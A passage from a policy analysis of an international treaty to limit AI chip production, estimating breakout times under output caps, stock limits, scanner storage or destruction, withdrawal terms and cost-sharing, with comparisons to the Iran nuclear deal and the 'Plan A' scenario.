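At full output, this gives the reference fab the 65,000 part-finished wafers mentioned earlier. At 1,170 wafer starts a month, the fab holds about 3,800 part-finished wafers, enough for 138,000 accelerators. Another 98,000 accelerators are in testing and packaging, so the whole line contains about 236,000 unfinished accelerators.

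A state with this quota could therefore break out without changing anything in the fab. If it expelled the inspectors and kept what came off the line, it would have 100,000 accelerators in about ten weeks, compared with the 25 to 34 weeks calculated for a state that starts with an empty line.

Iran's uranium limit was a little over a quarter of what one bomb requires. For a target of 100,000 accelerators, a quarter would be 25,000, or about two and a half weeks of this state's production. That is far too low, because each accelerator takes 24 weeks to make and the line normally holds 24 weeks of production. To stay under the limit, the state would have to cut its output from 505,000 accelerators a year to about 54,000. For a target of a million, a quarter would be 250,000, just enough to cover what the line normally holds.

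Making the year's quota in one batch would not solve the problem, because the state could leave the treaty while the line was full. The line would be empty for about half the year, but for several months it would hold up to 505,000 unfinished accelerators. Sending processed wafers abroad every week for packaging would be safer. The state would still have enough wafers in its fab for 138,000 accelerators, but none would be close to completion.

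Negotiators can limit HBM more tightly because a packaging plant doesn't need it until the dies arrive. Two weeks' supply for this state is about 98,000 stacks, enough for 20,000 accelerators. Modules in the packaging line could yield up to 79,000 more accelerators, so the state would have just under 100,000 unless it could make its own memory.

### Huawei's reserves

Huawei built up large stocks of foreign dies and memory before export controls cut off its supply. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, in violation of the controls. TrendForce reports that sources told CSIS the figure was just over two million, enough for a million of Huawei's two-die 910C accelerators.

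Chinese buyers had months of warning before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The plan leaked in August 2024 and took effect that December, according to a CSIS passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million HBM stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The 13 million stacks could equip 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each.

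Physical evidence supports the main part of this account. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

Huawei's reserves of TSMC dies and foreign high-bandwidth memory kept production going for about two years. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend accelerators shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. In September 2025, it expected the dies to last another nine months and the memory to run out by the end of the year.

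In Epoch AI's newer estimate, the HBM lasts longer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that a fifth of the accelerators fail in packaging. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would then have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million could equip 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because some accelerators made in 2025 used smuggled memory instead of the stockpile. It assumes that Huawei uses up the rest in 2026.

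Huawei was running a business, so it kept turning the parts into products. If it had saved them all for a breakout, the 10.4 million stacks could have equipped about a million 910Cs without any fab having to process another wafer. By Epoch AI's performance figures, these would equal roughly 800,000 H100s, eight times the smaller target used here.

Treaty negotiations would also give companies time to hoard, probably more than the four months they had in 2024. A stock limit should therefore set a baseline date before the talks became public and require suppliers' sales records from that date onward. Owners would have to account for everything they had bought since then and give up any excess. Governments could afford to buy the excess, since all 13 million stacks would cost about $3 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price for smuggled HBM.

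### The MIRI chip register

Article V of the MIRI draft would create a register of AI chips. The register would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work on the same task. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would list the location, type, quantity and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and then update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, and wait for approval.

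Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the limit for unregistered clusters because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the draft's limit on training. They also think smaller clusters would be hard to find and very few individuals own as many as 16 chips. The draft forbids owners from splitting a larger cluster to avoid registration. A state hiding 100,000 H100s in groups of 16 would need 6,250 separate places.

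The register seems to cover finished accelerators in a warehouse, even if they aren't plugged in, because they are in the same place. It is less clear whether it covers bare dies, which may count as AI chips but arguably have zero "effective computing capacity" without memory or packaging. A stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of any size isn't a cluster, because it contains no AI chips.

Article VI fills part of this gap, because monitoring of new production would start with the fabrication of processors and HBM. But it refers to "newly produced" chips, so a state that already had a reserve like Huawei's when the treaty took effect could argue that neither article covered that reserve. The 90-day updates are also too slow for dies, which a state could turn into accelerators in about nine weeks. The annexes should require every member to declare its existing dies, processed wafers and HBM,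 and update those figures at least monthly.

The notice period itself creates a small stock. If a state makes 505,000 accelerators a year and each waits 14 days at the packaging plant, about 20,000 would be there at any time, unless owners could give notice before the chips were finished.

### How many accelerators exist

Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The gap comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and use. If that is right, finished accelerators equal to about four million H100s were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI says this total excludes the unsold inventory of Nvidia and other vendors.

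Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia alone will produce another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would more than double the total by the end of the year. Three months of output at that average rate would be nearly six million.

Outsiders know who owns most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned a combined 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. That share excludes smuggled chips, which may have exceeded 100,000 in 2024 alone. These figures also don't show which country the chips are in, which is what matters for breakout.

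Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data and find that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known corporate owner. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's in H100-equivalents, so the number of devices is probably smaller.) Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, laboratories and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. If that share stays the same and Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia is right, over two million will be unaccounted for at the end of 2026.

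Estimates based on sales can't show whether a state is within a stock limit. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's revenue gave 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators sold through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said three million (Epoch AI). The difference is more than four times the smaller breakout target, even though Epoch AI trusts Nvidia's figures more than any other company's.

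### Matching wafers with accelerators

Inspectors would need to track individual items. At the packaging plant, they would record each accelerator's serial number with the identifiers of its dies and HBM stacks. They would scan the serial number again when the accelerator reached a monitored data center. If an accelerator left the plant but was never scanned at a data center, that would suggest it was missing.

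Accelerators waiting for installation would stay in locked storerooms under seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. If each seal covered a crate of 100 accelerators, four million accelerators would take 40,000 seals, so sealing whole rooms would be more practical. Inspectors would also open some boxes and run the accelerators, in case an owner had replaced them with defective ones.

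For unfinished chips, inspectors would balance the books:

**Dies on wafers started = dies in finished accelerators + dies scrapped + dies still in stock or in process**

The account for one month's wafers at the fab in the example might look like this after all of them have passed through packaging. The losses are illustrative.

| Entry | Dies |
|---|---|
| 1,170 wafers started, 60 dies each | 70,200 |
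| On 12 wafers scrapped in the fab | 720 |
| Failed the wafer test | 27,792 |
| Lost in packaging | 1,251 |
| In finished accelerators | 40,437 |

The last four entries should add up to the first. If they didn't, inspectors would look for the missing dies. They would also check the rejects for good dies, as under an output cap, and count broken wafers and failed packages before the owner destroyed them.

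HBM deliveries provide a second check. A plant that reports 40,437 single-die accelerators with five stacks each should have used 202,185 stacks, plus those lost in failed packages. If it received many more, it either has a reserve of stacks or made accelerators it didn't report.

To divert 100,000 dies in a year, this fab would have to hide about a fifth of its good dies, which inspectors should notice. Hiding 2% would be much easier, because packaging losses can vary by that much. At that rate, the state would gain about 10,000 dies a year, and 100,000 after a decade. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total for each fab from the day the treaty takes effect, and investigate losses that stay slightly above those of similar plants.

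## Expiry dates, withdrawal terms and shrinking margins

A treaty's margin, meaning the breakout time its limits secure, can shrink even if no member diverts any chips. The limits may expire on dates set in the treaty, or they may stay in force while better algorithms and chips let a state do more with what it is allowed to keep. Any member can also end the limits for itself by withdrawing.

### How the Iran deal's limits were to expire

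A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date, and the Iran deal had many of them. The UN Security Council's text of the deal gives this schedule:

| After | What ends |
|---|---|
| 8 years | The ban on making parts for IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, with wider testing six months later |
| 10 years | The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges |
| 15 years | The 3.67% and 300 kg limits, and the ban on enrichment at Fordow |
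| 20 years | Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day, when the deal came into effect. Under *Annex V*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes, the deal's longer commitments would have continued after that date. The centrifuge limit would have ended in January 2026 and the stock limit in January 2031, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*.

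The 12-month minimum breakout time was temporary too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists it among the ten-year provisions. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz later confirmed that the administration had been "focused on 10 years" for it, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*.

Under a confidential plan that the Associated Press obtained in 2016, Iran would start taking its IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges back out of storage in year 11 and have 2,500 to 3,500 of these models installed by the end of year 13. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) calculates that enrichment capacity would have grown from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600, a figure that includes two cascades of newer machines. Tripling the capacity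 cuts breakout time from 12 months to four, whereas the institute had estimated six months a year earlier.

In CBS News' *AP* report on the plan, a State Department spokesman replied that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" after year ten, partly because the stock limit would last until year 15. But the institute's estimate already assumes a 300 kg stock. Both accounts are consistent with a steady decline from 12 months in year 10 to about four at the end of year 13. President Obama had been blunter in April 2015, worrying in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* that by years 13 to 15 breakout time would have "shrunk almost down to zero". Nobody could test these forecasts, because Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

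A storage rule for chip tools would have the same weakness if it expired on a known date. Owners could prepare the bays and train crews before that date, so returning a scanner to service would probably take closer to 17 weeks (the fast estimate) than 26 (the middle one).

### Unlimited duration or a fixed term

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. The Executive Council would hold a review conference after three years and every three years after that. A review couldn't change the agreement by itself, because amendments need the Council's consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore stop the other from loosening or tightening a limit.

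Treaties of unlimited duration can still end. The United States withdrew from two of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke argues that nobody can yet specify what would make further AI development safe, and that experience under the limits would help. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of the agreements Finke surveyed on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer states when its purpose has been achieved and it should end.

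Finke also argues that a fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but may arrive while the danger remains. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing, and companies know when to lobby governments against renewal.

Fabs would make the first problem worse, because chipmakers order equipment years ahead. In the third year of a five-year treaty, a company could order scanners for delivery just after the treaty expires. A short term also weakens the case for destroying tools, since owners would expect to need them again soon. Finke's proposal concerns limits on training, which governments can raise in small steps, but restrictions on fab equipment need a longer commitment.

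### When the same limits buy less time

Finke, like Scher and colleagues, expects AI models trained with a fixed amount of computing power to keep improving as developers find better algorithms and data. The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason, but Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop. If progress continued, a state would need fewer accelerators to do something dangerous.

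The breakout formula can include this change:

**Breakout time = preparation + cycle time + packaging and test + (accelerators needed at signing ÷ A − stock held) ÷ (monthly output at signing × C)**

A is the factor by which algorithms have reduced the number of accelerators needed. C is the factor by which better yields, faster tools or better chip designs have increased the computing capacity of a month's output. The formula counts accelerators in H100-equivalents, so one improved chip can count as several. A domestic toolmaking industry affects preparation instead, by replacing tools that the treaty removed.

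Suppose that a million accelerators would be dangerous when the treaty is signed, and that over the next ten years better algorithms cut that number to 100,000 while the computing capacity of each wafer doubles. Rates measured in an unrestricted industry would be a poor guide to progress under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would restrict research on both algorithms and chips. Doubling is modest compared with the more than threefold gain from Nvidia's A100 to its H100.

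The table applies these assumptions to the reference fab, using Patel's scanner speed and assuming enough memory and packaging. The last row assumes that new scanners have a two-year queue at first, and that by year ten the state's own industry can supply and install one in 42 weeks, the earlier estimate for ASML without a queue.

| Limits in force | Weeks at signing | Weeks after 5 years | Weeks after 10 years |
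|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| One EUV scanner | 58 | 32 | 26 |
| One EUV scanner, with a permitted stock of 250,000 H100-equivalents | 50 | 26 | 0 |
| All EUV scanners in sealed storage | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| All EUV scanners destroyed | 160 | 155 | 66 |

At signing, a cap of one scanner adds 28 weeks to breakout, and sealed storage of all scanners adds 26. Ten years later, the cap adds less than two weeks, while storage still adds 26. Better algorithms reduce the number of wafers that a state has to process, but its engineers still have to reassemble and calibrate the first scanner.

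After six years, the stock limit no longer delays breakout at all, because the permitted 250,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a state to break out on the day it withdraws. A limit that counted devices instead of computing capacity would fail sooner.

These failures would come sooner if algorithms improved faster. If better algorithms cut the number of accelerators needed tenfold in three years, the permitted stock would be enough in less than two years. After three years, the scanner cap would add just over two weeks to breakout. If research restrictions worked well and the number needed only halved in ten years, the cap would still add seven weeks at the end of that period.

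Destroying scanners loses most of its advantage over storing them if the state learns to make its own, and China's progress with DUV machines makes that a real possibility for at least one major power. The estimated breakout time with stored scanners could rise if skills and parts deteriorate, or fall if better AI helps engineers calibrate the scanners faster.

Storing EUV scanners also delays breakout less once older processes are good enough. With a 28 nm process, the reference fab would need 81 weeks to produce the equivalent of a million H100s, but only 28 weeks for 100,000. Once the target falls to 100,000, a state with a suitable design would have no reason to wait 50 weeks for its EUV line. Storage therefore keeps adding delay only if the treaty also restricts older processes.

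### How much notice a leaving state gives

A member of the MIRI agreement could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording common in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice. Finke recommends four months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

The table adds each notice period to the time the reference fab needs to make 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that the state obeys every limit until the day it leaves the treaty, and that the fab contains no AI wafers at that point.

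| Source of the notice period | Weeks of notice | Weeks to 100,000, tools in place | Weeks to 100,000, EUV scanners in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 52 | 77 | 103 |
| Finke | 17 | 42 | 68 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 | 38 | 64 |
| Any of them, if the state ignores it | 0 | 25 | 51 |

A state could use the notice period to prepare without breaking the treaty. It could train crews and, unless the treaty forbade it, design an accelerator for its own manufacturing process. If its fab was already making AI chips under a quota, the state could withdraw with the production line full of unfinished chips.

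Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build. Members need to be free of the agreement by the time the new one opens, or they may lose their lead. Scher and colleagues instead want a long period, so that the remaining members have time to make sure the departing state can't build dangerous AI.

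A treaty could use both periods, letting members train AI again after four months but making them wait 12 for their stored tools. Finke's argument concerns the freedom to train on accelerators that a member already has. It gives little reason to release scanners after four months, because even if they worked at once, a fab would need about six more months to produce useful numbers of accelerators with them. The drawback is that members could do what the agreement exists to prevent after only four months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

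### Article XV, paragraph 3(a)

Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state can't keep its fabs by waiting out the 12 months. Paragraph 3(a) requires it to remove or permanently disable all its large AI chip clusters and other assets that could help to create superintelligence, including "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment". Anything removed would have to go to a place under control approved by the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

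The paragraph covers much more than AI production. Under the draft's 28 nm threshold, a state that withdrew would also lose its tools for making modern phone and computer chips. A state with large fabs might not remove its tools in time, since clearing TSMC's fabs of EUV scanners could take about three years. Breaking the optics in place would be quicker, and inspectors could confirm it more easily than a promise to ship the machines later.

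Article XV also doesn't suspend the veto of a Council member that has given notice of withdrawal, so the United States or China could give notice and then veto every proposed destination for its tools. It would still have to disable the tools, but it could spend months arguing about where they should go.

The more serious objection is that a state that leaves to build advanced AI has no reason to comply. The state in Finke's scenario would leave because a rival was catching up, and paragraph 3(a) would require it to give up its accelerators and fabs at that moment. It would probably expel the inspectors instead. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and sanctions did not stop its nuclear program.

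Removing tools when the treaty takes effect avoids this problem. Storing a fab's EUV scanners adds about 26 weeks to breakout, whether or not the state later follows the withdrawal terms, as long as it has no other route. If the same removal is due only on exit and one leaving state in ten complies, it adds less than three weeks on average. Even that average overstates the benefit, because the states that comply are likely to be the least dangerous. However, early removal costs owners far more, since they lose production during every year of the treaty, while an exit rule costs them nothing unless their government leaves.

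Paragraph 3(a) would still be useful as a warning. A refusal to hand over tools is a visible breach, and it could come months before the state had new accelerators. The draft weakens this by setting no deadlines within the 12 months, so a state could appear to cooperate until the last week. Negotiators could require the state to seal its EUV optics within 30 days of giving notice, and treat failure to do so as the start of a breakout. Other governments could then begin sanctions or cut off spare parts while the inspectors were still in the country.

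Scher and colleagues list other barriers that don't depend on the withdrawing state's goodwill. Governments could place critical infrastructure in third countries, or fit AI chips with locks that need regular approval from several members. Tools and optics stored abroad would work similarly.

### Tying limits to breakout time

Negotiators could agree on a breakout time instead of a fixed number of wafers, and adjust the limits to preserve it:

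**Permitted monthly output = (accelerators needed − stock held) ÷ (target breakout time − all other delays)**

With a one-year breakout target and no stock, the limit at signing would be 4,250 wafers a month, the figure calculated earlier for a million accelerators. At the rates assumed above, the limit would fall to about 950 after five years and 210 after ten.

One EUV scanner can handle about 3,500 wafers a month at Patel's speed, so the limit would fall below a single machine's capacity within the first year. After that, the treaty would have to require the removal of the last scanner or limit another stage of production. An indexed cap can therefore preserve the margin for a large target, but it soon amounts to banning the tool it covers.

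Iran's confidential plan contains a simpler version of indexing. For years 11 to 13, inspectors would have measured the output of the advanced centrifuges, and the permitted number would have changed every eight months, falling as output per machine rose. But it could not fall below 2,500, the allowance for machines producing 5 SWU or more a year. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that at 6 SWU each, total output would have reached 15,000 SWU instead of about 12,500. This floor gave Iran an incentive to make its centrifuges faster, so a chip treaty should not include one.

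The plan also held output steady rather than breakout time. Holding breakout time steady would require an estimate of how many accelerators are dangerous, which is far more open to dispute than a centrifuge's performance. The MIRI inspectorate would have some of the evidence, because Article XIII would let it test models trained within the limits to learn what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Those tests would inform the limits on training, clusters and research, but the article doesn't mention the production limits in Article VI. The inspectorate's head could tighten the same three limits for 30 days in an emergency without waiting for the Council, but this power doesn't extend to chip production either. Negotiators could add production limits to both provisions.

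### Making the limits tighten or continue by default

If members can't agree on a new estimate, the old limit stays in place and the margin shrinks. Under a schedule of automatic reductions, each cut would take effect unless the Council agreed to suspend it, so a single veto of the suspension would protect the margin. To keep pace with the rates in the example, the output limit would have to fall by about 26% a year and the stock limit by about 21%.

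The schedule could also be wrong. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, fabs would lose capacity for no benefit, and one member might veto relief simply to hurt another's chip industry. If algorithms improved faster, the scheduled cuts would be too small. Regular technical estimates could trigger cuts beyond the fixed schedule, which would serve as a minimum.

Negotiators can make extension automatic in treaties with an end date. Finke's proposal seems to do the reverse, since members must agree before the two extra years begin. Limits would be safer if they continued until members agreed to end them.

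Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained of serious violations, the old sanctions returned unless the Security Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to stop their return.

Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, less than two months before the resolution was due to expire. The Council did not continue the relief, and the old sanctions applied again from 27 September, according to the United Nations Secretariat. Russia, China and Iran argue instead that the Europeans' use of the mechanism was legally void, so the resolution expired on 18 October and the UN sanctions ended permanently (Opinio Juris, *UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

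Sanctions work only if governments apply them, so a dispute over which outcome applies by default can weaken them even after the procedure is complete. With chip tools, the default can be physical, such as keeping scanner optics in a third country. If the members disagree about whether the treaty has expired, the optics stay there until that country's government decides to release them.

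## Combining provisions and sharing the cost

Negotiators would probably combine several provisions, but the delays from each don't simply add up, because only those on the critical path count.

### Three packages for one fab

The first package contains only an output cap. The reference fab keeps its six EUV scanners, and its owner may make 505,000 accelerators a year, which is the quota for a state with a tenth of the world's AI chips.

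The second package keeps that quota and adds sealed storage and stock limits. One EUV scanner, enough to fill the quota, stays in use, and five go into storage in the same country. The state may hold two weeks' supply of HBM but no reserve of bare dies or finished accelerators.

Under the third package, crews destroy the EUV scanners, remove the immersion scanners and multi-patterning tools, and convert the fab to 65 nm chips. The state has no advanced packaging plant and has to send its processors abroad for packaging.

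The table leaves out accelerators already running in monitored data centers. It assumes that the state can obtain enough memory. For the first two packages of provisions, it also assumes that the state can package chips as fast as the fab makes them.

| Package | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap alone | 0–25 | 0–30 | The size of the reserve, then processing and packaging |
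| Cap, storage and stock limits | 10–27 | 43–58 | Unfinished accelerators for the small target, scanners for the large one |
| Near-total removal, packaging abroad | 79–167 | 90–178 | Delivery of new EUV scanners |

Under the first package, the state can store ten weeks of permitted output and have 100,000 accelerators on the day it leaves the treaty. Storing a million would take two years of output. A state with no stored accelerators and no AI wafers in its fab needs the full 25 or 30 weeks.

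The second package rules out the warehouse. While the fab is filling its quota, however, sealed storage does not lengthen a breakout to 100,000 accelerators, because those are already on the production line and will come off it in ten weeks. Storage does slow a breakout to a million accelerators, which takes 43 weeks if crews return the five scanners in 17 weeks, and 58 weeks if the line starts empty and only the remaining scanner is used.

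Sending processed wafers abroad for packaging would improve the second package of provisions. If the dies in the fab work only with HBM, the state has to start new ones that can use slower memory. It would then need about 31 weeks to match 100,000 H100s, three times as long as before.

The third package depends on ASML. The low figures assume that it sells new scanners immediately, and the high ones assume a two-year queue. If ASML refuses, even China would probably need years to develop its own scanners. The 65 nm line is a poor substitute, since the state would have to package and power more than five million accelerators to match 100,000 H100s.

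### Provisions that add nothing

The next table starts from the third package, with ASML willing to sell at once, and relaxes one provision at a time.

| Change to the third package | Weeks to 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Allow packaging at home | 79 |
| Allow new chip designs | 79 |
| Let the state keep its accelerator photomasks | 79 |
| Store the EUV scanners at home instead of destroying them | 63 |
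| Convert the fab to 28 nm instead of 65 nm | 28 |

A mask shop can write a new set of photomasks in five or six weeks, and engineers can redesign a large chip for slower memory in about a year. Both tasks would be finished before the new scanners were working. The redesigned chip would need only conventional packaging, so with advanced packaging banned, the state would need just four more days of wafer production. Under the second package of provisions, the same ban adds 21 weeks to breakout, because the fab is still running and packaging is the missing step.

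The last row shows how easily one loose provision can undo a strict package. The state could make accelerators on the 28 nm line, and because each would do only about a tenth of an H100's work, ordinary memory could keep up with them. The package would then lengthen breakout by only three weeks, even though the owner would have lost its EUV scanners and most of its revenue.

Negotiators should test a package in this way before they sign it. Some redundancy is worthwhile, since a packaging ban would matter again if a state had hidden a few scanners. But each extra provision brings more inspections and disputes, so they should first drop any rule that adds no time in any plausible breakout.

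The owner's cost isn't proportional to the delay either. Under an output cap, the reference fab keeps most of its $4.1 billion in yearly sales. With one scanner left, its 5 nm sales fall to about $710 million, though it could earn something by making older chips on its idle DUV tools. Conversion to 65 nm would leave it with less than a third of its original sales. The second package therefore costs the owner much of what the third does, yet under it a state could still have 100,000 accelerators in ten weeks.

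### What each country would give up

Seven states negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal, but only Iran had to limit its enrichment. A chip treaty would have to restrict industries in at least six places, and most of them have no frontier AI program to trade away.

| Where | What it has | What near-total removal would cost | Position if the treaty collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced fabs and packaging | The processes that earn 61% of TSMC's wafer revenue | Needs new scanners from ASML |
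| South Korea | 83% of HBM revenue, Samsung's advanced fabs | HBM sales of about $16 billion a quarter | Keeps its ordinary memory plants |
| United States | Leading chip designers, some advanced fabs, many toolmakers | Most of its designers' accelerator sales | Keeps its designs, needs new scanners |
| Japan | Resist tracks, test machines, scanner lasers | Orders for advanced tools | Keeps the factories that make them |
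| Netherlands | The only commercial maker of EUV scanners | EUV sales of $13.8 billion a year | Decides which customers to supply |
| China | 7 nm fabs without EUV, a growing memory industry | Its best fabs and its imported immersion scanners | Relies on its own, less proven scanners |

If every state accepted the third package, nobody could make the accelerators that the treaty still allowed. One fab the size of the reference fab could supply the whole world under the cap of five million a year calculated earlier, so the parties would have to agree on a site. That site would be extremely valuable to seize, because about 97,000 accelerators would leave the production line every week. The fab and the packaging plant would therefore need to be in different countries, preferably ones that the United States and China both trusted.

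Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would not initially have seats on the Executive Council in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that would fit the Netherlands and South Korea. But each new member would get a veto, which it could use to block limits on its own industry. The draft requires Council members to pay for the inspectorate and sets up no fund for owners who lose equipment.

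A fund could collect money from the countries whose companies own the accelerators, since those companies would keep using them. Five American firms owned 71% of the world's stock of accelerators at the end of 2025. On that basis, the United States would pay about $28 billion of the $40 billion needed to replace TSMC's EUV scanners. Congress would have to approve the money, and Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American courts would also hear property claims and that the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. Cash also would not fully compensate Taiwan, where many people regard the chip industry as a reason for other countries to defend the island.

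### Equal rules and unequal delays

A ban on EUV scanners would apply the same rule to everyone but lengthen breakout for only one side. Breakout at a Taiwanese 5 nm fab would go from 25 weeks to 31, if the fab had a 7 nm line to fall back on. A Chinese fab of the same size would need 31 weeks with or without the ban, because SMIC already works without EUV.

China could call that a fair result because neither side would have a head start, while American and Taiwanese negotiators could object that China would have given up only a prototype. The parties have to decide whether they want equal breakout times or equal sacrifices before they argue about numbers.

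Sealed storage has the opposite bias. Suppose two states store every scanner they own and have no older process to use in the meantime. If ASML's engineers help the first state, it can have a scanner running in 17 weeks and 100,000 accelerators in 42 weeks. Without that help, the second state might need 65 weeks to make as many accelerators.

Different rules for each state could bring their breakout times closer together. The first state could store its scanners in a third country that would refuse to release them after a breach. The state would then have to buy new ones, which would bring its breakout time to about 67 weeks even if ASML had no queue. The second could keep its scanners in a warehouse at home. The Dutch government could narrow the gap more cheaply by promising to withhold parts and engineers from any state that broke the treaty, including allies. China would want strong evidence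 that the Netherlands would withhold them from the United States.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite for its quantitative caps, is a discouraging precedent for unequal limits. It required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships and allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. A chip treaty could avoid stating a ratio by setting one breakout time for all members and letting inspectors work out what each fab had to give up. The limits would still be unequal, but the treaty would include the reason for the difference.

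### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would let chip production grow enormously and would rely on threats rather than on delaying breakout.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes terms under which both governments tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers. Auditors in the factories check that every new AI chip goes to a data center that both sides can inspect. The planners estimate that governments could also find 98.5% of existing chips. Consumer hardware would stay mostly unrestricted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if its production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, governments might introduce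 tradable permits or have chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

These terms deal with diversion but don't lengthen breakout. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's own figures that the world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. With that much capacity installed, a state that seized its own accelerators would not need to wait for a fab to make more.

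Plan A would deter defection through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China's data centers would be in Canada, with the same arrangement in reverse. Each side's fabs would be in special zones within the other's reach, because a state that lost only its data centers could soon refill them with new chips.

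Plan A postpones destroying fabs until somebody cheats. Owners lose nothing while the deal holds, which is a large advantage over scrapping scanners at the start. But a government then has to detect the breach and order the attack, possibly within days.

Forethought doubts that a government would give the order. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept the loss of its own data centers and fabs to destroy America's. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States, because Plan A lets countries keep some accelerators in storage, out of reach of the attacks, in the proportions they owned before the deal. Forethought calculates that after both sides had destroyed everything else, China's computing capacity would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

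A second critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. One of the planners replied that they had left the rules loose on purpose, and that even a deal with loose rules would be a big improvement on having no deal.

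Breakout provisions could fill part of that gap. A government that suspected cheating could stop deliveries of photoresist or refuse to release stored optics, and could reverse either step if it turned out to be wrong. But these measures would do little while the other side had a vast stock of working accelerators. They suit a treaty that keeps that stock small, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

### Monitored production or dismantling

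Some readers of Plan A want governments to go much further and dismantle the supply chain. They would destroy the fabs, the EUV scanners and the equipment that builds the scanners, and disperse the teams that run them. If the agreement then collapsed, they argue, the race could not restart for 10 or 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate again. They also trust officials more to control large machines than to control research on algorithms.

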